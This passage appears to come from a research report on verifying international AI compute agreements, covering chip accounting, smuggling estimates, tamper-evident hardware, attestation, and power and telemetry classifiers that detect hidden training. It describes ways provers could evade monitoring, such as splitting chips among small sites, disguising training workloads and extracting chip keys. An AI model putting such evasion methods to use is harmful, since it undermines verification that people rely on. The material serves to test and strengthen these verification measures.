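Clerical mistakes instead make the estimate too high. If typing errors stop the verifier from matching 5 percent of the shared chips, the overlap falls to 6,840 and the estimated total rises by about 530, to 10,530. That increase is larger than the 200 chips the method was meant to find. Testers can measure this error by giving the verifier two lists with a known overlap and realistic mistakes.

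With a third list, the verifier can check whether two of the lists tend to include the same chips, but still can't detect chips missing from all three. A more direct test is to have a cooperating government hide a known number of chips as carefully as a violator would, then count how many appear on any list. If none of 100 hidden chips does, the verifier should treat its estimate of the total as a lower limit.

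### Searching for undeclared data centers

A verifier can also search satellite images for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this reliably detects data centers above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data center from other large buildings.

Epoch's public catalogue, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents, covers facilities that house 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems, which captured an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. These are the nearest figures to a measured detection rate, but they are a poor guide to how well a treaty inspectorate would do. Epoch's catalogue covers only large sites that public sources can confirm, and an intelligence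 agency has better images and other sources. However, hardly any of the owners were trying to hide their sites, as a treaty violator would.

A fairer trial would use a country with a complete register of its data centers. The testers would withhold the register, give analysts the images, grid data and purchasing records that a verifier would have, and measure what share of the sites of each size the analysts found. The trial would also need some disguised sites, because results from ordinary sites alone would overstate how well the method works.

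A prover can make hidden chips harder to detect by dividing them among smaller buildings. One hundred thousand chips in a single building would draw well over 100 MW, but 20 buildings of 5,000 chips each would draw about 6 MW per building, which is below the satellite threshold. Methods for training one model across several data centers are improving. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain and treat the search for secret buildings as a supplement.

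A prover might also choose an unusual location. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 chips in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Many common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable.

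Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues consider it unlikely that heat would reveal them outside shallow, calm water, and they rate listening devices only slightly better. The capsules would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and the world has around 60 cable-laying ships, most of which broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised factory. Nobody has tested these desk estimates against a hidden facility.

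Purchasing records could also help reveal uncounted chips. The post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes borrowing from anti-money-laundering work, where investigators combine scattered data to find suspicious patterns. It mentions a tool that the author's acquaintances in Ukraine built to estimate the country's computing capacity by searching the government's procurement website. A hidden data center needs transformers, cooling units and network switches as well as chips, so its operator would have several purchases to conceal. But the method is still a proposal and has no detection rate.

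Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on sites already under monitoring and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as algorithms improve and a violation needs fewer chips. Small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more candidates to check. But if a verifier could track all new chips from the factory, it would only have to search for those made before the agreement began.

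### What export controls reveal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a full-scale test of chip accounting, with real smugglers trying to avoid detection. The test is imperfect because nobody knows how many chips have actually been smuggled.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch combined two separate estimates. One starts from alleged cases of diversion, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that total up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the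 volume each one handles.

| Estimate | Middle value (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From cases of diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sellers in China | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch's middle value for this share is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If known cases involve 100,000 chips, the total smuggled would be a million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based its guess partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

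Two other estimates are similar in size, but they are weak confirmation. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's seller estimate also follows the Center's method, so an error in that method could affect all three.

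None of them uses overlapping lists, and the public evidence would not support that method. For example, Epoch could not tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China were also part of a $2.5 billion diversion scheme alleged in an American indictment. Without serial numbers on both lists, an analyst cannot measure their overlap. Customs officers and investigators could make the method usable by recording the serial number of every smuggled chip they find.

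That indictment shows how a front company can make sales records misleading. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending Nvidia chips to a company that passed most of them on to China. They say the front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, so a visit to its premises might have exposed the scheme. One visit may not be enough, though, since Epoch's list of alleged smuggling includes a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

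Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best public example of a mismatch between chips imported and chips counted. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

Any audit would easily detect a gap of that size, but the gap does not show where the chips are. They could be in storage, at a site that Nvidia did not visit, or in China. Epoch's model therefore allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none of them. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the American government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

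Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was questioned about the case by the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He placed the diversion with the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, that some attempts to inspect its shipments had been refused, and that Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

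In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of lying about having counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and cites reports that some have appeared in Shanghai. Nvidia's general counsel had testified to two House committees a day earlier. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said this testimony contradicted Huang's and left them doubting the rigor of Nvidia's controls. A verifier that relies on a manufacturer's count is trusting a company that earns money from the sales it is supposed to police.

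An agreement also needs a rule for blocked inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that the party is hiding something, as nuclear inspectors may do. Without such a rule, a prover that expects to fail an inspection can refuse it and leave the verifier with an unexplained gap.

Nvidia's main technical response is Fleet Intelligence, software introduced in 2025 to help locate its chips. By December 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data center chips. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install the software. It will let Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during government inspections. Nvidia also plans physical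 checks after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the installation requirement or what the penalties will be.

One hundred thousand chips are about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. A bigger problem than the small share is that honest operators will install the software but smugglers will not. For chips that do report, testers would need to know how often Fleet Intelligence detects that someone has moved, unplugged or impersonated a chip, and how often it raises a false alarm. Nvidia does not appear to have published either rate.

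Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which has support from both parties, would as introduced in 2025 require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If it becomes law, the location reports would cover a much larger and less select group of chips, and investigators could compare the reports with the serial numbers of chips found in China.

### How much could stay hidden

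*AI 2040: Plan A* gives the most specific forecast of what a determined search could achieve. It estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips by identifying the giant data centers from their size and power use, and tracing the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The 1.5 percent left hidden would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, or three times as many as the example site has.

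The optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's 80 percent interval for the unmonitored share of the world's computing power is about 0.1 percent. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and different intuitions within the team, and notes that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

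The evidence from export controls suggests that 1.5 percent is optimistic for the present. Smuggled chips alone made up about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's middle estimate, and public records don't show who owns hundreds of thousands to millions of chips. But a treaty could still count many of the smuggled chips, because China, if it joined in good faith, could search for them inside its own borders, which American investigators cannot do. If smuggling stopped, the share would also shrink as the world's stock grew. The 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled would be only 0.3 percent of a stock of 200 million.

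Plan A does not depend on finding every chip. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a state training dangerous AI on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That delay is meant to give the monitored projects time to make AI safe first. It could be shorter if such an effort needed fewer chips, even if the count of hidden chips was exactly right. If better algorithms reduced the requirement tenfold, 300,000 hidden chips could do the work of 3 million.

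## Testing whether sensors, seals and chip reports resist tampering

Counting chips shows what hardware a prover has. To learn what the hardware does, the verifier installs instruments such as power meters and network taps, or relies on signed reports from the chips themselves. This equipment sits in the prover's building, possibly for years, so the verifier needs a reason to trust what it reports. The assumption that the equipment is trustworthy is too broad to test, but it can be split into four narrower assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

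| Assumption | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The factory built the device as designed | The tap's processor contains a hidden circuit | Design review, formal proof, destructive inspection of random units |
| The device measures the right thing | A power meter covers only half of a rack | Calibration against a second instrument |
| Nobody has altered it since installation | Someone opened the case and closed it again | Blind trials with planted tampering |
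| Its reports arrive unchanged | The verifier receives last week's readings again | Altered, repeated and missing messages, sent on purpose |

### Matching a device to its design

A laboratory has to destroy a chip to check it against its design. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, technicians strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout the manufacturer disclosed. They then work out which circuit the layout forms and check that it matches the design documents. The semiconductor industry already does this to analyse faulty chips and settle patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list reliably matching a scanned chip to its design as an open problem. Speed is a smaller obstacle. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could save time by taking 100 copies and stripping each one down to a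 different layer.

Inspectors should randomly choose which units to destroy from those they would otherwise install. Suppose the verifier has 10,000 identical processors for its taps, and a saboteur has altered 100 of them. If inspectors destroy 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. If the saboteur altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Destructive sampling detects sabotage of a whole production run well, but is poor at detecting a few altered units meant for particular racks.

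Scanning also cannot reveal a flaw in the design, since every unit will match the flawed design. Reviewers have to study the design to find such flaws, and for a small circuit they may be able to prove mathematically that it behaves as specified for every possible input. Such proofs are laborious and get much harder as a system grows. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual computers apart, because some have only tens of thousands of lines.

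Even a proof combined with a scan leaves some doubt. Researchers have demonstrated hidden alterations that are nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope, although Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that a targeted inspection might find some of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

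### Checking what a sensor measures

A meter can work correctly but be attached to the wrong cable. To check for this, an inspector attaches a second meter to the supply that the first is supposed to measure, and compares their readings while the operator switches known equipment on and off. The equipment must draw enough of the metered load to show up in the readings. One server at the example site draws 10 kW, less than 0.01 percent of the site's 125 MW, so a meter on the main supply would not register it, but the same server is an eighth of the load on a rack of eight. For a network tap, the inspector can send known data through the cable and check that the tap produces the right fingerprint.

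The second instrument should come from a different supplier, because two meters with the same flaw can give the same wrong reading. For chips, Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier would have to rule out a decoy, which is a genuine security module that has no control over the rest of the chip.

### Seals, enclosures and unclonable functions

Protections against later changes differ in strength. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker could defeat. Tamper-resistant measures make an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack happened, but do not stop it. Tamper-respondent devices react to an attack, for example by erasing their secret keys.

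*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) states that tamper evidence is enough for verification if it prevents a prover from altering many devices unnoticed. A stronger response to tampering is needed only if the device must also prevent future forbidden uses of the chip.

A seal is the simplest tamper-evident device. It closes a case so that nobody can open it without breaking or disturbing the seal. Inspectors compare the seal with a record made when they attached it. Seals are cheap enough to use on every server, but attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals.

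A secure enclosure adds sensors. Its walls may contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures changes in how they reflect. The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the machine.

A physically unclonable function produces a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. In an enclosure, these could be differences in the mesh. The device measures the mesh and calculates the key each time it starts, instead of storing it. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements change, so the device calculates a different key and can no longer sign valid reports. This protection works without a battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

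Petrie and Aarne found four products with such enclosures that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defenses, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a prover who wants to hide a large training run would have to defeat hundreds of enclosures.

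An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. The makers of these products did not have to solve that problem. O'Gara and colleagues point out that nobody has tested existing protections extensively on high-performance AI chips.

### Blind trials with planted tampering

The most direct way to test seals or enclosures is to tamper with some and see whether inspectors notice. For example, testers could open and reclose 20 of 200 sealed servers, then ask inspectors to examine all 200 without telling them how many were opened. Some of the other 180 should show signs of rough handling or authorised repairs, so that the trial also measures false alarms.

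If the inspectors notice all 20, the 95 percent upper bound on their true miss rate is still about 14 percent, by the formula given earlier. If they also flag 9 of the 180 servers that nobody tampered with, their false-alarm rate is 5 percent, which would mean about 625 false alarms each time they examined all 12,500 servers at the example site.

A 14 percent miss rate may be tolerable because a large violation involves many machines. Suppose the prover has tampered with 250 of the 12,500 servers, enough for a run on 2,000 chips, and inspectors examine 200 servers at random. Even if they miss 14 percent of the tampered servers they examine, they have a 97 percent chance of noticing at least one. As in any test that uses planted violations, the 14 percent bound covers only the methods that the testers tried.

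Testing more tampering methods helps, but each method then gets fewer attempts. If the testers divide the 20 tamperings equally among five methods and the inspectors catch every one, the upper bound on the miss rate for each method is about 53 percent. To lower that bound to 14 percent for all five methods, the testers would need 100 tamperings in total. Inspectors are also likely to be more alert during an announced trial than on an ordinary visit, so the testers should include some of the tamperings in routine inspections.

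### Signed reports from chips

Attestation lets a chip report on its own identity and software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how it works in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. When the machine starts, it fingerprints each piece of software before running it and adds the fingerprint to a record. The verifier then sends a random number, and the chip returns the number and the record, signed with a key unique to that chip. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report is new. The verifier then checks that the record matches the one that approved software would produce.

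A valid report can still mislead, and testers can check for some of the ways this might happen.

| Gap | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| The record omits a setting that affects what the software does | Change each setting in turn and see whether the record changes |
| Someone changes the software after the machine starts | Make a harmless change on a running machine and request a new report |
| The machine also runs a workload that no report covers | Run one and see whether any other instrument reveals it |
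| Someone extracts the key from a chip | Give a red team real chips to work on |
| Someone at the manufacturer signs false reports | Review how the company guards its keys, since the reports themselves would look genuine |

Incomplete records may be the most common problem. The security firm Trail of Bits identified them as an important source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI processing. Approved software may also break the rules, so reviewers need to read its code and confirm that the program on the machine was built from it.

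Unreported workloads matter more for a treaty than for ordinary customers, who care only about the software that handles their own data. MIRI's draft treaty sets a strict limit of 10^24 operations, which Gloria Z calculates that 1 percent of the capacity of 10,000 chips could perform in about 100 days. The example site has ten times as many chips, so 1 percent of its capacity would reach the limit in under two weeks, even if every report the verifier received was true. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that the confidential-computing features of AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which all frontier training requires.

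Reports also have to reach the verifier. A digital signature makes it easy to detect a changed message, but not a missing one. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each device send an "all OK" signal on a fixed schedule, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. Testers can withhold, delay, repeat and alter messages to see whether the verifier's staff respond to each.

None of these checks helps if the prover has copied a chip's key. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical differences in their hardware instead, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. A larger trial would be needed to test whether the method can tell 100,000 chips apart, and a red team to test whether one chip can imitate another.

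### A guarantee processor for every chip

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, combine most of these protections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a small guarantee processor next to each AI chip and sealing both, with the chip's memory, inside a secure enclosure. One enclosure could also hold several chips. The guarantee processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result, so the prover doesn't have to reveal its model or data. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secrets on the guarantee processor and the AI chip, including the signing key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses.

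In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it can monitor the chip's work without relying on the chip's own reports. They suggest building it into the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Other companies could do this without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers had to build the system into the AI chips themselves, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

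Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and letting outsiders scan randomly chosen units. Part of the processor could be a programmable chip with a regular structure, which might make irregularities easier to spot. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could do the same calculation, and the majority answer would be accepted.

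Petrie and Aarne set out a development program costing $10 million to $100 million, with tests for each component:

- **Enclosure:** tests under conditions close to those of a working data center, including maintenance, followed by an outside red team and a check that staff can work with it. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods.
- **Guarantee processor:** manufacture of real units, a security red team, and an audit of whether people who had no part in making the processor can trust it. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years for the design.

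Maintenance could be the hardest of these conditions to meet. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, the example site would have nearly 50 failures a day. Technicians could fix some without opening an enclosure, but every authorised opening is also a chance to disguise tampering as a repair, so a trial that left out repairs would miss one of the main risks. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody reopens, with spare chips inside to take over from those that fail.

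### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for decades to build electronics that two rivals both trust. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that processes the measurements internally and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, while the inspectors have to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that lets the host fake a pass.

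Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed almost 30 years of attempts to build trusted measurement systems and found none that was widely accepted. An inspector may need to examine the device after the measurement to be confident in the result. The host has reason to refuse because the device has by then handled classified data, and no prototype has satisfied both sides.

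The designers knew that simplicity would help, but mostly failed to achieve it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, came closer by using a simple 8-bit processor and publishing its software and circuit diagrams. It was the first such project to pair a nuclear-armed state with one without nuclear weapons.

Kütt and Glaser built their inspection device around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the chip to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

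In their test, a radioactive cobalt source stood in for a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium added stood in for a fake. The computer compared each measurement with a stored template, and its scores clearly separated 150 measurements of the "genuine" object from 150 of the "fake". Each measurement took two to three minutes. The experiment showed that very simple electronics can make this comparison. It did not test whether a host and an inspector would both accept the device, and inspection of the processors with X-ray microscopy was still only planned. More recently, *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* described an information barrier that uses analog electronics.

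Old processors are too slow for most AI verification. The Apple IIe system could record at most about 20,000 radiation events a second, whereas a tap on a single fast data-center link has to handle millions of packets a second. Old electronics might suit slower tasks, such as monitoring an enclosure's sensors, but the main processors in a tap or a FlexHEG would have to be modern.

### Cross-checking devices that each side trusts alone

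Cankaya concludes from this history that researchers should give much lower priority to chips that two rival states can both trust. MIRI argues in its draft that finding no flaw in a complex chip does not prove it has none, and that a state has the resources to hide one well. MIRI also cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

Gloria Z agrees that the biggest problem with attestation is that hardware is hard to audit, but is more optimistic about solving it. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan already exist, and some have gone into commercial products such as Chromebooks. Companies that sell private AI services also have a commercial reason to make their hardware easier to check. But publishing a design doesn't show that the factory followed it, and private customers don't usually have to worry about a government working with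 the chip's maker.

Cankaya's alternative is to let each side use processors that only it trusts and to have the other side check everything they send. At a network tap, this works as follows:

1. The verifier supplies a tap that fingerprints the traffic and sends the fingerprints out along an optical fiber.
2. A splitter divides the light, so that the prover receives an exact copy. The prover recalculates the fingerprints and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
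3. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and changes the timing.
4. The relay might alter the fingerprints, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's tap for comparison.

The splitters and similar optical components are the only parts that both sides must trust. A basic splitter is made of fused glass fibers and has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. If an examination would destroy it, inspectors can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also recommends keeping the tap's logic simple enough to inspect physically and leaving complicated analysis to other machines.

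*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* applies the same approach to the random numbers that the equipment uses to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. If one side alone chose the numbers, it could hide its own message in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the equipment combines the two. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

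The main advantage of cross-checking is that testers can plant the failures it should catch. They can rig a tap to send extra data or a relay to change a fingerprint, then see whether the other side notices. A FlexHEG's designers can plant flaws too, but even if reviewers find them all, a cleverer flaw may remain, and there may be nothing outside the guarantee processor to catch it when it acts. Cross-checking can also miss things. A rigged device can leak one bit of information each time it deliberately produces a fault, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

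The design still requires each side to trust its own chips, and Cankaya's standard for that trust is that the chips were made domestically. Even an ordinary optical receiver contains a sophisticated signal processor, and Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such parts takes years. The standard would suit the United States and China better than a country or an international agency without chip factories. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of the draft, objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because the scheme cannot detect a data center that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya agreed but treated the problem as outside the design's scope.

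The two approaches overlap. Petrie and Aarne would also use processors from several manufacturers and add physical inspections as a further defense, and Cankaya accepts seals and unclonable functions as additional layers. They disagree about which component the whole scheme should depend on. The nuclear record supports Cankaya's choice for equipment that has to work soon, but a guarantee processor would observe the computation more directly than a tap at the edge of a server group.

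Neither approach has passed the tests needed to show that it resists tampering. The software simulation in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, but not in a setup where two rival parties check each other. A first demonstration would need only one AI server, one tap and one verification server, and the paper estimates that a small team could develop it in a few months. Specialists in computer and physical security would then have to attack it.

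## Testing whether power and telemetry reveal undeclared training

A verifier that trusts its instruments must still interpret their readings to tell whether any of the 12,500 servers at the example site are training a model while the prover claims that they run only inference. Monitoring power and telemetry relies on the assumption that training leaves a physical trace that inference does not, even when the prover tries to hide it. Five studies from 2026 tested this assumption. Three ran training and inference on real chips, one simulated a data center, and one calculated how much computing a power meter could miss.

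### The trace that training leaves

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, the chip applies the changes. Inference needs only forward passes.

The optimizer update is the most distinctive part of a training step. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports detecting this dip with a probe around the power cable of a single chip.

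The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second. It is high while thousands of chips calculate together, then drops by roughly 30 percent while they exchange results before the next step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes sharper swings, from peak power to idle within milliseconds.

Chips in a training run work in unison, so their power swings add up: 10,000 synchronised chips produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's. If the chips ran independently, their fluctuations would partly cancel out, and the total would be only about 100 times as large, the square root of the number of chips. Inference is closer to this independent case because servers handle requests that arrive and finish at different times. A training run's rhythm can therefore stand out even in the power supply of a whole site.

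Training and inference can look alike on a single chip. During inference, the chip first reads the user's prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. Reading the prompt involves heavy arithmetic, much like the forward pass in training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 non-training workloads and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. A verifier therefore needs to look at how a chip's activity changes over time, as well as how hard the chip is working.

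### Recognising training on one server

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides once a second without slowing the chip, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in data centers. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which used one of 59 disguised workloads. The remaining 537 runs were inference or other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

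They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, to label 30-second stretches of readings, and it labelled 98.2 percent correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth it had not seen, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate.

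Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed disguises to beat the current classifier and retrained it with those disguises included. The disguises fell into 20 families. Some changed the chip's activity level or memory use, some imitated other programs, and some mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed several of them almost completely, but after retraining it caught every disguise it had been trained on.

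A real prover may use a disguise that the classifier has not seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left each of the 20 disguise families out of the training data in turn. The classifier detected 92.2 percent of unseen disguises on average, but less than 90 percent for five of the families. In the last round, when the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings, the classifier detected the hardest disguise only 43 percent of the time.

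Disguises that spread training over several chips did much worse. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of them, because traffic between chips provides extra clues. This is encouraging, since a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. However, these experiments used at most eight chips in one server, and the multi-chip disguises came from the round before the attacker could see how the classifier worked.

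Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe outside the chip to measure the current supplied to one Nvidia H200, taking 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, so accuracy was still 94.6 percent when they kept only one sample in 256.

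They made another 680 recordings with training disguised in four ways, which broke up the training work, slowed it or mixed it with inference. For three of these strategies, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training even though it had not been trained on that strategy. For the fourth, which mixed a lightweight form of training with a large amount of inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent. The optimizer update took about 1 percent of each of these recordings, so it barely affected measurements taken over the full five seconds. Adding a rule to detect the update's brief dip raised detection to at least 98 percent.

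That last figure deserves less weight than the others. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to improve detection of this particular strategy, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect unseen disguises. They also tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their own recordings, but it added some on recordings held out from tuning.

Hiding training has drawbacks for the prover in both studies. For the same amount of data, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and a prover can spread this work out but cannot avoid it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those speeds, a 100-day run would take about 140 to 325 days, giving the verifier more time to detect it.

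### Recognising declared work instead

Both classifiers learn from examples of training and are weakest against disguises that those examples do not cover. Kimpson's monitor avoids this problem because it learns only from the declared work. It caught the 188 planted episodes described earlier, and in separate runs where training and inference shared the chip, it flagged every window.

This approach works well only if the verifier has good recordings of everything the prover is allowed to do. When Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings from one session as the reference, the check flagged 11 percent of the rest of that session and 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. The verifier would have to record far more normal behaviour for a prover serving many models to changing numbers of users than for the single small model in this experiment.

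The monitor's false-alarm rate is also less certain than its single alarm in 8.8 hours suggests. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but the test was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

Kimpson also tested how well the other approach transfers by rebuilding Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all the hidden training in the shared-chip runs, but it also labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading, but it missed one of the hidden runs entirely. The rebuilt classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals, which may explain part of this. But Gargiulo and Kulp's inference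 recordings consisted entirely of prompt reading, so the classifiers mislabelled a kind of work they had been trained on when it was recorded with another model and measuring set-up. A verifier should test any classifier on the prover's own declared workloads before relying on it.

### Looking for the rhythm in a site's power

A meter on a site's main supply would be much simpler to install than 100,000 probes. Companies keep recordings of their sites' power private, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such recordings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In the simulation, one large workload uses 90 percent of the AI power, and eight small training jobs share the rest. The large workload is inference if the prover is honest and training if the prover is dishonest.

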